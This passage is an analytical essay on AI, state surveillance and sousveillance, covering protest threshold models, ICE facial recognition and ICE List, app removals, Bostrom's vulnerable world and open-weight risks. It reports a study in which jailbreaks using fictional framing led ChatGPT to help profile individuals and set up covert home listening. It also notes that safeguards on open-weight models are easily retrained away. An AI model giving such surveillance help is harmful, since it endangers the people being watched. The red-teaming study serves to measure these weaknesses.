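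Open weights could make surveillance worse by giving a model to institutions that would not otherwise have it. Pan observes that a government that uses American or Chinese AI to watch its people depends on suppliers who may cut it off. If it has downloaded the weights, they can't. Open weights would also let an employer or a local police force use a model for requests that a provider of hosted AI would refuse. Scott's warning about open weights therefore applies better to weak states, companies and minor agencies than to the United States or China, which can train their own models.

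### Why early detection matters

In both of Hirshleifer's formulas, the opposition already exists. But a government may be able to stop an opposition from forming, which takes much less strength than defeating it later.

Granovetter (1978) explained in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* why a small change can stop a large protest. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before she does. Imagine 100 people in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts shouting, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 join.

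Now suppose the police have detained the person with threshold 1 that morning. The first person shouts, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people, so the protest stops at one. Granovetter got the same result by replacing the person at threshold 1 with someone at threshold 2. He remarked that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in one case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the other, although the two crowds were almost identical.

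The earlier the missing person would have joined, the smaller the protest. If the police detain the person with threshold 50 instead, 50 people still join. Even if they detain one of the hundred at random, the average turnout falls to about 50. A method that identifies only 90 of a country's 1,000 organisers, as in the cautious setting that Lermen and colleagues calculated, could therefore greatly reduce turnout if those 90 tend to act first.

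Surveillance can also raise the thresholds. Granovetter assumed that joining a riot becomes safer as it grows, because the police are less likely to catch any particular person. Facial recognition weakens this protection, since the police can film the whole crowd and visit people at home later, as they did in Moscow. If fear raises every threshold by one, nobody has a threshold of 0 any more and the protest never starts.

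Real crowds are less fragile than this one, in which each person waits for an exact number of others. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated crowds whose thresholds followed a bell curve averaging 25% of the group. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the crowds of 100 turned out almost in full and the rest failed. When people sometimes joined a little too early or hesitated a little too long, all of these crowds turned out in full within about 25 rounds. Crowds of 1,000 needed only ten rounds, while groups of ten remained very unpredictable even after 100 rounds.

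If this is right, removing a few people is a poor way to stop a large crowd that wants to act, but it may well stop a group of ten. A government therefore has good reason to find groups while they are small, and software that reads messages and maps contacts is suited to that. The simulation may also overestimate the crowd's chances, because Macy and Evtushenko let people who joined too early go home. Under a government that watches closely, those people may be in prison by the next round.

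Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, let both sides choose how much effort to make. The government spends effort *r* on stopping an opposition before it organises and succeeds with probability *S*(*r*). The opposition spends effort *p* and, if it does manage to organise, brings the government down with probability *G*(*p*). So

chance that the government falls = (1 − *S*(*r*)) × *G*(*p*)

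Better technology makes both repression and organising easier. The government represses more because repression is easier and because it expects the opposition to try harder. The opposition has conflicting incentives, since organising is easier but it expects more repression. Dragu and Lupu prove that, in their model, better technology always raises the chance of stopping the opposition early, but can raise or lower the chance that the government falls. Suppose the chance of stopping the opposition early rises from 80% to 90%, so fewer movements ever appear. If the chance that a movement which does appear brings down the government rises from 30% to 50%, the government's overall chance of falling drops from 6% to 5%. If it rises from 30% to 70% instead, the overall chance rises from 6% to 7%.

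One side may even stop trying. Under Hirshleifer's difference rule, if one side values winning four times as much as the other, the side that cares less may do best by spending nothing and accepting a small chance of success, about 7% in one of his examples. A ruler who expects prison after losing office probably cares more about winning than most citizens do. A country may therefore be quiet because its people have given up, and Dragu and Lupu warn that fewer shootings of protesters might only mean fewer protests. Field evidence is needed to show whether governments with better technology face fewer opposition movements.

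### What could limit the watchers

The complementarity argument assumes that a state can use the resources it has. Four things might prevent this: encryption, rivalry among agencies, rulers' ignorance of what people think, and the need for human enforcers. AI would weaken some of these limits more than others.

Encryption helps the weak more than the strong, because it costs a dissident almost nothing and can stop a ministry with a million times her budget from reading her messages. The ministry can still try to break into her phone, and AI that finds flaws in software makes this cheaper. A ministry could also have AI agents pose as activists and join thousands of group chats, whereas the Stasi had to recruit a person for each circle of friends. Further automation would therefore weaken the protection people get from encryption, even if no one broke the encryption itself.

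A government may also ban an app that helps its opponents. Dragu and Lupu consider a technology that helps only the opposition, and give WhatsApp as a possible example. In their model, the government responds with more repression and becomes more likely to stop the opposition early, but it is still worse off than it would be without the technology, so it would block it if it could. Governments that can block such tools while keeping the ones that suit them are the most likely to stay in power.

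A state's agencies may also fail to work together. The police may hide their best informants from the intelligence service, and a ruler may want them to compete, because one agency that knows everything could blackmail him. Such rivalry makes the state weaker than its total resources suggest, but it does not reliably protect the people being watched. The most fragmented system that Sania and colleagues examined is Flock Safety's network of number-plate cameras, which operates in more than 6,000 American cities. Businesses and homeowners' associations own the data their cameras collect, but informal sharing has let federal agencies get around state laws on such data, and with so many parties involved, nobody is clearly responsible for abuses. AI makes it easier to search many agencies' records at once, but a ruler would still have reason to fear whoever runs the combined system, so automation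 would only partly weaken this limit on the state's power.

Rulers who punish criticism have trouble finding out what people think. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang argues that AI has the same problem, because people under repression hide their views and leave little useful data for training. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes an earlier summary of the work, which reports that in an experiment on censorship in China, the more censorship and repression there had already been, the less accurately AI could identify what to censor. Roberts adds that this could be worst in a crisis, when people suddenly say things the model has never seen. Governments can add data from freer countries, which Yang considers valuable for repressive AI (*The Authoritarian Data Problem*). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects this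 to help only up to a point, and users keep inventing new puns and euphemisms.

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, add that officials distort the surveillance data that reaches the leadership. Local officials hide incidents when leaders demand stability and exaggerate threats when leaders demand vigilance. In 2022, for example, officials in Henan reportedly turned the Covid health codes of angry bank customers red to stop them from travelling to a protest.

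Automation could reduce this kind of distortion, because a camera that reports directly to the capital bypasses officials who might alter reports to protect their careers. It helps less with citizens who pretend to be loyal, and leaders who trust a precise-looking score may be even more surprised by a revolt. Thresholds are especially hard to observe, since people may not know in advance how many others would have to revolt before they joined, and this will continue to limit how well revolts can be predicted.

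Anastasopoulos and Lian go further and argue that better AI can never free a ruler from choosing between punishing too many innocent people and missing too many opponents. They are right that the choice remains, but Pan argues that Chinese officials accept many false alarms to miss nobody. She thinks a backlash is likely only when surveillance spoils daily life for much of the population, as the Covid lockdowns did in 2022. Roberts notes that more accurate surveillance might cause less backlash, which would make the system stronger. Anastasopoulos and Lian also accept that AI is good at identifying people the state already suspects. A government that wants to stop small groups early can start with known dissidents and their friends, without predicting what everyone else will do.

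Further automation would do most to reduce the need for human enforcers. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writes that autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that people "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". Dragu and Lupu count agents' pay and the losses when agents disobey among the costs of repression. Software that flags people and freezes their accounts reduces both.

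Human reluctance has never been a dependable protection. Iran installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, many women kept defying it, and in January 2026 millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces. The regime survived because armed men fired on the crowds, killing perhaps more than 30,000 people. Anastasopoulos and Lian rightly treat this as a failure of surveillance technology, but it also shows that a government can find people willing to shoot, in this case partly by bringing in foreign militias. The regime still depended on those people, and it might have fallen if enough of them had refused. A government with armed drones that reliably obeyed orders would not face that risk.

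## Whether citizens can watch the powerful in return

In *The Transparent Society*, the American physicist and novelist David Brin (1998) argues that nobody can stop the spread of surveillance, so freedom depends on everyone being able to watch everyone else, including officials. He thinks that hiding from the state, with encryption or anything else, will fail in the long run and that people should insist on watching it in return.

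In the opening chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*, he describes two cities with cameras on every lamp post and hardly any street crime. In one, only the police see the pictures. In the other, anyone can call up any camera on a wristwatch, including those inside police headquarters. An officer in this second city follows procedure very carefully when she arrests a teenage shoplifter, because she knows that many strangers are watching.

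Brin thinks these are the only two choices, because cameras keep getting smaller and cheaper. By the end of 1997, the price of a hidden camera had dropped from $2,500 to $399. He expects the rich and powerful to have such devices whatever the law says, so a ban would mainly keep them from everyone else. He also calls criticism the only known cure for error. Leaders hate it more than most people do, and they can escape it if nobody sees what they are doing.

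In *Sousveillance*, Mann, Nolan and Wellman (2003) gave watching from below that name, from the French words for "below" and "to watch". Steve Mann, an engineer at the University of Toronto, had built early wearable cameras. In 2001 he and his students wore them in shops and restaurants in a large Canadian city. Shops that filmed their customers usually objected when customers filmed back, often citing an unwritten rule. Mann aims his cameras at organisations and their staff, whereas Brin wants everyone to be visible to everyone.

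Brin's argument needs three premises:

- Citizens can observe officials and find out who they are.
- Exposure leads to sanctions, such as dismissal, prosecution or a lost election.
- Mutual visibility does not harm citizens more than it harms officials.

Mann and his co-authors' best-known example is George Holliday's video of Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King in 1991. Millions of people saw it, but a state court tried four officers and convicted none. Federal prosecutors then brought a second case, and in 1993 a jury convicted two. Even very clear evidence led to convictions only because a second set of prosecutors was willing to use it.

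### Equal information and unequal power

The security expert Bruce Schneier made the classic objection to Brin in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008). He imagines a police officer who stops someone and asks for identification. With the person's name, the officer can search police databases, open a file or add the person to a watchlist. The person can ask for the officer's name too, but can't do anything comparable with it.

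Schneier suggests thinking of someone's existing power as an exponent that determines what new information is worth to them:

value of information = *I*^*p*

where *I* is the amount of information and *p* is power. Suppose a citizen has *p* = 1, the police have *p* = 2, and both have 10 units of information. It is worth 10 to the citizen and 100 to the police. If both get twice as much information, it is worth 20 to the citizen and 400 to the police, who are now ahead by a factor of twenty instead of ten. If strength grows in this way, the police's chance of winning rises from 91% to 95% even under Hirshleifer's ratio rule. The exponent is only an image and he measured nothing, but it makes his objection stronger than the complementarity argument, because the police gain more even in proportion to what they already had.

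Other critics doubted that visibility would ever be mutual. Techdirt's *Transparency Isn't A Substitute For Privacy* (2008) argued that officials who want more cameras in the street will not want them in police headquarters, so citizens would give up privacy and get nothing in return. Boing Boing (2008) added that nobody can check whether the powerful have disclosed everything.

Schneier argues that forcing openness on government reduces the gap in power between government and the public, while forcing it on ordinary people widens that gap. He gives the example of Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old murder suspect in New York who secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective denied under oath that he had questioned Crespo. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years in prison instead of 15 and charged the detective with perjury.

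Brin's reply, *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, argues that citizens have long dealt with unequal power by setting elites against one another, for example regulators against tycoons. They can also join organisations that pool their influence and so raise their common "Schneier exponent". He expects that the powerful would decide who is powerful enough to deserve scrutiny, and would exempt themselves. He also compares society to a restaurant, where diners could easily eavesdrop on one another but rarely do because the others would notice. If paper screens separated the tables, people could listen through them unnoticed.

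The point about pooling is good, but the restaurant is a poor model of a camera network because diners can see who is staring at them and can't arrest each other. Someone searching a city's cameras from a bedroom is invisible unless the system also tells people who has looked for them, an idea Brin raises only as a question. The law can decide who deserves scrutiny by what people are doing instead of how powerful they are. For example, an officer acts for the state when making an arrest but not when at home. That distinction is harder to maintain once activists publish officers' names, because a name can lead to a home address.

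### Naming masked officers

In June 2025 Dominick Skinner, an Irish activist living in the Netherlands, founded ICE List, a website that names staff of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Many ICE officers wear masks during arrests. According to Politico, Skinner's AI tool uses images from videos of raids to generate a likely image of the whole face. Volunteers then run the result through public face-search engines such as PimEyes. Skinner said the method works if at least 35% of the face is visible, and estimated that the group had named at least 20 officers.

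Techdirt's *Activists Are Using AI To 'Identify' ICE Officers* rejects the claim that 35% of a face is enough to identify an officer, and argues that the police should not be trusted with such a tool either. The software has to invent the hidden part of the face, and the search engine then looks for people who resemble the resulting image. A mistake could expose a stranger to people's anger at the officer.

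The Catalan newspaper Ara later reported that Skinner had exposed about a hundred officers with AI, and that some 200 volunteers were helping the site. In mid-January 2026 he received leaked staff data that, according to Migrant Insider, more than tripled a database of 2,000 people. The leak therefore added at least 4,000 names, some forty times as many as the AI had produced. Skinner took the leak as a sign of discontent inside the government. If he was right, one unhappy insider did more for sousveillance than the software, and a government that replaced its staff with loyal AI would risk fewer such leaks.

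Much of the reaction was against those who exposed the officers. Senator Marsha Blackburn told PimEyes in a letter that its technology endangered officers, and the Department of Homeland Security issued a statement against ICE List. Publishing an officer's name leads to punishment only if an employer or a court acts, and here the employer sided with the officers.

The officers have a face-recognition tool of their own. 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* describes how an officer can point a phone at someone, search 200 million images and see the person's name, date of birth, nationality and whether an immigration judge has ordered deportation. In *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, Cox (2026) reports a plan to give potentially more than a thousand agencies an app that checks immigration status in this way. Anderson (2026)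 reports in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* that some local police already had access to the technology by June 2026. This is almost exactly Schneier's example, since both sides can try to put a name to a face, but officers can detain the person they identify and volunteers can only publish the name.

Using AI to examine public spending avoids many of these problems. The civic group with 5,000 contracts to check doesn't need anyone's photo or address, and anyone can compare its accusations with the documents. It still needs an auditor, a prosecutor or angry voters to act on what it finds.

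### Removing the apps

ICEBlock was an iPhone app that let people report where they had seen immigration officers. Apple approved it in April 2025. On 24 September a gunman attacked an ICE facility in Dallas, and two detainees died. Apple removed ICEBlock and similar apps on 2 and 3 October, and Pam Bondi, then attorney general, said publicly that she had demanded ICEBlock's removal. *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents’ safety* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Apple later said it had acted out of concern for agents' safety, including concerns the Trump administration had raised.

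That is a serious reason to remove an app that shows officers' current locations, but a much weaker reason to remove Eyes Up, an archive of videos of ICE's activity that did not show them, as Novaknown's *Apple’s ICE App Sweep Also Removed a Video Archive* (2026) points out. Apple had examined and approved Eyes Up the month before, but cited a rule against "mean-spirited" content when it removed the app.

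The apps depended on Apple much as users of hosted AI depend on its provider. Tsai (2025), in *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store*, noted that ICEBlock had no website or Android version, so removal would eventually put an end to it. In 2019 Apple removed a similar app that Hong Kong protesters used, but they could still open its website on their phones.

In February 2026 the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech organisation, sued government officials on behalf of Mark Hodges, who created Eyes Up, and Kassandra Rosado, whose Facebook group about ICE had disappeared after the Justice Department contacted Facebook. The *Rosado v. Bondi Complaint* (2026) relied on a 2012 appeals court ruling that protects people who record the police in public, and on a 2024 Supreme Court ruling against officials who coerce companies into censorship. In April a judge ordered the officials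 to stop, which Techdirt welcomed in *Court To Bondi* (2026). The government settled in November and accepted a permanent ban, according to Focal News' *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026).

Brin could fairly claim this as a success, since an organisation with good lawyers helped two private citizens beat the federal government. But the government had got its way within days by making a demand, while the citizens needed thirteen months and a lawsuit to obtain its promise not to do so again. The order also binds only the government, so Apple can still reject such apps on its own initiative.

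### Rules on masks

In 1998, Brin wondered whether ordinary people would respond to face-search software by wearing masks in public. In the United States, immigration officers have since started wearing masks, and several states have tried to ban the practice. In May 2026, New York banned officers from wearing masks on duty, but a federal judge put the ban on hold on 3 August (Vielkind, 2026, *Federal judge blocks New York’s ban on ICE agents wearing masks*). She left in place another part of the law, which forbids formal cooperation agreements between local police and ICE.

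Federal lawyers argued that officers would be in danger if they had to show their faces. According to Park (2026), in *States Try to Unmask ICE Agents. Feds Are Fighting Back*, the lawyers cited as evidence an art project that claimed to recognise ICE agents but did not work as an identification tool. If that is right, sousveillance that identified nobody still gave the government an argument for secrecy.

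Brin's first premise is therefore only half true of these officers. People can film an arrest, and the video may show a crime, but a court cannot punish an officer whom nobody can identify. The officers' superiors know who was on duty, so a government willing to investigate could identify them. Sousveillance works best where part of the state is independent and willing to act, and it protects people much less when a ruler controls the courts and prosecutors.

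### The cost to private people

Visibility can harm a critic more than it harms an official. David Streever sent a harsh email to the acting director of ICE, and five months later federal agents turned up at his home. He knew the director's name, but the agency knew where he lived and had agents to send. Joffe-Block (2026), in *Judge blocks DHS from acting against a man over a harsh email*, reports that a court order now prevents the government from threatening Streever further.

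Private people can also turn these tools on one another. A stalker who has photographed a woman on a train can use the same face-search engine as ICE List's volunteers. An employer or an angry neighbour could spend a few dollars to have an AI agent look for the person behind an anonymous account. Officials often have guards and government lawyers, but an anonymous critic may have no protection except a false name. Brin anticipated some of this and asked whether his open city should deny convicted felons access to the cameras, since felons might use them to follow someone home, but that would not stop a stalker without a criminal record.

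Spying within households is even harder to fit into Brin's scheme. An abusive partner may know the other's phone passcode, so encrypted messages are no safer than any others. Someone who hid a microphone at home used to have to listen to hours of recordings, but AI can now transcribe and summarise them. Being able to watch the abuser in return is little help to someone who is afraid to leave. Brin's open city bans cameras in homes, but he also argues that laws cannot keep small cameras away from people who want them. An abuser could therefore hide a camera in a bedroom and be its only viewer, with nobody watching him.

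Chatbots may help people with little technical skill to spy on others. For *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) sent ChatGPT 110 requests in seven categories, including profiling individuals, inferring private traits and writing surveillance software. Half stated the task plainly, and the rest were jailbreaks, which use tricks such as a fictional story to get round a model's safeguards. Hussain used the public website without logging in, began a new session for each request and reviewed every answer by hand.

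ChatGPT gave substantial help with 33 of the 55 plain requests (60%) and 40 of the 55 jailbreaks (73%). When Hussain added a short jailbreak text to the 22 plain requests that had failed, eight more succeeded. ChatGPT helped with 12 of 17 requests in the category covering profiling, locating and identifying individuals. It also helped with covert listening in a home. Of the 40 successful jailbreaks, 35 produced answers with no legal or ethical warning and no suggestion of a less intrusive alternative. A few answers combined a refusal with code for a narrower version of the task.

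These percentages do not show how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance requests in general, because Hussain developed the requests by trial and error to get a range of answers. The plain requests and the jailbreaks also covered different tasks, so the gap between 60% and 73% does not measure how well the jailbreaks work. The tests ended in May 2026, and OpenAI's website did not show which version of the model was answering. Only one person graded the answers, though the grades two AI models gave separately matched that person's 84.5% to 95.5% of the time.

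Hussain did not compare ChatGPT with an ordinary web search, and accepts that much of the information is probably available elsewhere, though scattered, so a skilled surveillance engineer may gain little. Hussain expects more benefit for unskilled people and for states with little technical capacity. AI can do work that an opposition movement lacks the staff for, but it can also help a jealous husband spy on his wife.

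The provider of a hosted model can shut out some people who use it for surveillance. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that it linked to China. The people behind them had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for finding human-rights protests on social media and reporting them to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI could not have stopped these people if they had run an open-weight model on their own computers.

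## The argument that dangerous tools in many hands lead to mass surveillance

A downloaded model that helps a jealous husband spy on his wife harms one household. If models could also help one angry person kill millions, governments might decide to watch everybody. Broad access would then have led to the domination its supporters wanted to prevent. That would falsify premise 5 of their argument, that misuse by the many does not provoke a worse concentration of power.

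The best-known version of this argument is about technology in general, with AI mainly as a tool for the police. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than careful policy.

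### The easy nuclear bomb

An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and as far as anyone knows only states have ever had one. Bostrom imagines a world with different physics, in which Leo Szilard, who first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, discovers in 1933 that anyone can cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

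Szilard could not keep this secret for long, because persuading other physicists to stop their research would mean telling them why. Governments could close physics departments, but somebody would rediscover the method or leak it. After the first few cities had been destroyed, governments would ban glass, seize batteries, raid homes and pay informers. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, societies break up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

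His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot watch people closely enough to reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate on global problems when their vital security interests are at stake.
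- People and states have many different motives, and a few of them would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

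Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a world of 8 billion, that is more than 8,000 people. They would not need to cooperate, and the threat of prison would not deter them. If each could destroy a city with a battery and some glass, civilisation would probably not survive.

A weapon that is harder to make can be just as dangerous as an easier one if a single use does enough damage. Most cities would probably survive if a team of five needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. But if the same team could instead make a virus that kills billions, only one such team anywhere would have to succeed to cause a catastrophe.

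### The high-tech panopticon

Punishing such people afterwards is useless, so the police would have to find them beforehand. Bostrom describes one possible system, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that upload everything they record. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide people's identities until an investigation needs them. Other people and AI systems supervise the officers.

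Bostrom estimates that the surveillance system would cost $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output. At the price of GPT-6 Luna, software can already read a whole country's text messages for about 20 cents per person a year, though analysing constant video would cost far more.

He does not recommend building this panopticon. He calls the hypothesis a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. The opposing reasons he names include that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people too cautious to say anything unusual. He does not say which side is stronger.

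Bostrom does argue that waiting for a clear threat might be a mistake, since a black ball could leave only days or hours to react and the surveillance system would take years to build. A government could build it early and leave it mostly switched off. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a later ruler could switch on, but adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a crisis.

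Such a system would also need to be extremely accurate. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. In a country of 50 million with one plotter per million, that means 50 plotters and 5,000 innocent prisoners. To stay within that limit, the system could wrongly accuse only one person in 10,000. Software that clears 99% of innocent people would wrongly accuse about 500,000.

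### Weighing catastrophe against tyranny

Suppose a million people are able to cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of doing so. The chance that at least one of them does it in a given year is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

Over ten years the chance is 63%. Now suppose surveillance stops nine in ten of these attacks, which cuts the yearly risk to about 1%. It also adds a yearly risk *t* that somebody uses the system to establish a lasting tyranny. If the tyranny would be exactly as bad as the catastrophe, the surveillance gains nothing when

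(1 − 0.01) × (1 − *t*) = 1 − 0.095

which gives *t* ≈ 8.6%. An added risk that high would make tyranny more likely than not within eight years, so in this example only someone who thinks surveillance is extremely dangerous should reject it.

The answer changes a great deal with the number of people who have the weapon:

| People able to cause a catastrophe | Yearly risk without surveillance | Yearly risk if surveillance stops nine in ten | Added yearly risk of tyranny that cancels the gain |
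|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 1.0% | 8.6% |
| 10 million | 63% | 9.5% | 59% |
| 100 million | almost 100% | 63% | almost 100% |

With 100,000 such people, surveillance would do more harm than good if it brought a tyranny risk of about 1% a year. With 100 million, surveillance that stopped nine in ten attacks would still leave a 63% chance of catastrophe every year, so civilisation would not last long with or without it. If 8,000 people attacked every year, the police would have to stop all but about one in 800,000 attacks to keep the yearly risk at 1%. This is why Bostrom thinks the worst black balls would require almost perfect policing.

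Nobody knows the real numbers, and the two outcomes may not be equally bad. A civilisation that loses 15% of its people might recover within a few generations, while a lasting tyranny by definition does not end soon. If the tyranny would be twice as bad, an added risk of tyranny of just over 4% cancels the gain in the example with a million people.

### When the watchers are the danger

Maxwell Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, argues that a global surveillance state would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. In many of the deadliest events in history, states killed or starved their own people. A government tasked with preventing every dangerous invention must stay in power to do it, so it would have reason to crush dissent. It might also suppress harmless industries that could produce rivals, as merchants and industrialists once rivalled Europe's feudal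 landowners. It would want nuclear weapons and powerful AI for itself, so it would search for dangerous inventions ("black balls").

Readers of the essay objected that Tabarrok treats Bostrom's analysis as a recommendation. One added that strong surveillance might be needed only for certain activities and only during a dangerous period. That would be much less frightening than a permanent world state, provided that someone could make the surveillance stop when the period ended.

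States are also dangerous owners of technology. According to Bostrom, the United States and the Soviet Union had about 70,000 nuclear warheads between them at the peak of the Cold War. During the failed Moscow coup of August 1991, the plotters briefly held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. Bostrom accepts that watching citizens does little to restrain governments that have reasons to strike first, and he thinks it could make wars between states worse. He looks to global governance to address this problem.

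*Some thoughts on open-source AI* suggests that people fear terrorists disproportionately, and that a more central risk is North Korea becoming able to kill billions. North Korea's police are very unlikely to stop their own government. If governments accounted for half of the attacks in the example with a million people, surveillance of everyone else would only reduce the yearly risk from 9.5% to about 5.4%.

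Surveillance might also create some of the attackers it is supposed to find. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after a young scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. More surveillance could therefore create more people who want to destroy everything, which would seem to justify still more surveillance.

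A novel is weak evidence, and Ćirković calls for research on the question. The effect would also have to be large. Suppose surveillance doubled the number of attempted attacks in the example. If it stopped nine in ten of them, the risk would be about 2% a year, still far below 9.5%. If it stopped only half, the risk would be back at 9.5%, and people would have given up their privacy without becoming any safer.

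Ćirković would rather reduce the number of people who want to attack. Bostrom guesses that halving that number would reduce the risk from easy weapons of mass destruction by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker or thousands. By the same reasoning, surveillance that stops nine in ten attackers would reduce the risk by only about 17% to 33%. Imperfect surveillance therefore looks much less useful when the weapon's power is unknown than in the example, where one attack is always enough.

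Ćirković's other proposal is to map possible technologies in advance and leave the black balls in the urn. He compares this to a mechanic who can repair a car without knowing every part, because he knows what each group of parts does and which groups tend to fail. A good map would help governments decide what research to avoid, but it would also show attackers where to look, which was the difficulty Szilard faced. Ćirković offers both ideas as additions to Bostrom's, and accepts that in an unlucky world something like the panopticon might still be necessary.

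### Whether defence could be enough

Tabarrok thinks most black balls have antidotes. Cheap vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems could defeat an engineered virus without anyone watching laboratories. He considers faster research in many fields safer than slow research because it makes an antidote more likely to arrive before the danger or soon after it.

One reader replied that an antidote must be deployed as well as discovered, and that a vaccine must reach billions of people while an attacker has to release a virus only once. Tabarrok answered that a technology only counts as an antidote if it is cheap and powerful enough. If a virus costs $5 per infection, the antidote might have to be a vaccine at $1 a dose. This definition makes his claim harder to refute but does not show that such a vaccine will exist. Bostrom's argument has a similar gap. He defines a black ball as a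 technology against which ordinary defences fail, so his hypothesis cannot show that any particular virus is one.

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who created the Ethereum blockchain, gives a more practical account of defence. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people without giving more power to a central authority. He imagines a new virus appearing in 2042, when most buildings already filter their air. People have pocket devices that test the air or their breath for the virus, and any modern medical facility can soon make a vaccine from published instructions. About 60% of people put on a mask when the device beeps and stay at home when they test positive, and the virus disappears within two months.

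If air filters have already cut the number of people each patient infects to two, and 60% of patients then infect nobody, the average falls to 0.8 and the outbreak shrinks. So a defence can succeed even if 40% of people ignore it, whereas surveillance may fail if it misses a single attacker. The system collects data from people's devices, but Buterin would use cryptography to stop anyone from using the data for another purpose.

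Buterin discusses Bostrom's freedom tag and objects that "the center is often itself the source of risk". As examples, he writes that government-funded research may have started the Covid pandemic, a claim that remains disputed, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

Yet he shares much of the worry about premise 5. He criticises people who want to decentralise technology without caring whether it favours attack or defence. If attack is easier, he expects either a catastrophe or a self-appointed protector who takes power permanently. So in his view, broad access avoids this danger only if defence keeps up with attack.

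The objection he found most compelling is that there may not be time. Some people in AI safety expected human-level AI within three years and superintelligence three years later, which would be too soon to fit the world's buildings with air filters. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* adds that people may abandon defensive technology if it goes against their incentives. For example, a landlord who pays for clean air gets only a small part of the benefit.

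### Software flaws and viruses

Whether AI in many hands favours attackers or defenders may depend on the kind of attack. The companies that signed the July 2026 open letter on open weights wanted defenders to have models comparable to the attackers', so that many teams could find and fix vulnerabilities. Their argument was about cybersecurity, where a phone maker can send one fix to every customer within days.

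Amodei doubted that this holds everywhere. In his reply (Anthropic, 2026), he worried that a sufficiently capable model could quickly help turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid vaccine programme. He presented this as a fear that rigorous tests should confirm or refute. Neither he nor the signatories have shown whether attackers or defenders benefit more.

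They could both be right, each about a different kind of attack. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* suggests that biology may be harder to defend because engineers can keep strengthening computer systems, while human bodies change very little and remain easy to harm. Filters and masks partly avoid this problem by keeping the virus out of the body, but only where they are already in place.

Tests so far give some support to both fears. Open models can find and exploit software flaws about as well as the best closed models could some months earlier. By mid-2025, leading models were outscoring expert virologists on a virology test. These results measure what a model knows or can do, but not whether an attacker could complete the laboratory work. Safeguards on downloadable models are also weak. Stephen Casper reports in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that even the better safeguards withstand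 at most a couple of hundred steps of retraining meant to remove them.

### Deaths now against larger risks later

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) tried to put numbers on the choice of whether to release open-weight models. He considered models that significantly help people with only basic technical training to make biological weapons. Anthropic had just said it could not rule out such abilities in its closed model Claude Opus 4.

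Greenblatt estimates that releasing the weights of such models would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, compared with keeping them closed behind good safeguards. Most years would bring few deaths. The average comes mainly from a small chance of a pandemic like Covid, which killed around 30 million people. He thinks open weights would raise that chance by somewhat more than 0.1% a year. A rise of exactly 0.1% would give

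0.001 × 30 million = 30,000 deaths a year

so the rest of his estimate has to come from a somewhat larger rise or from even worse events. He stresses that a few extreme cases could dominate the total, for instance if one widely reported attack inspired many more.

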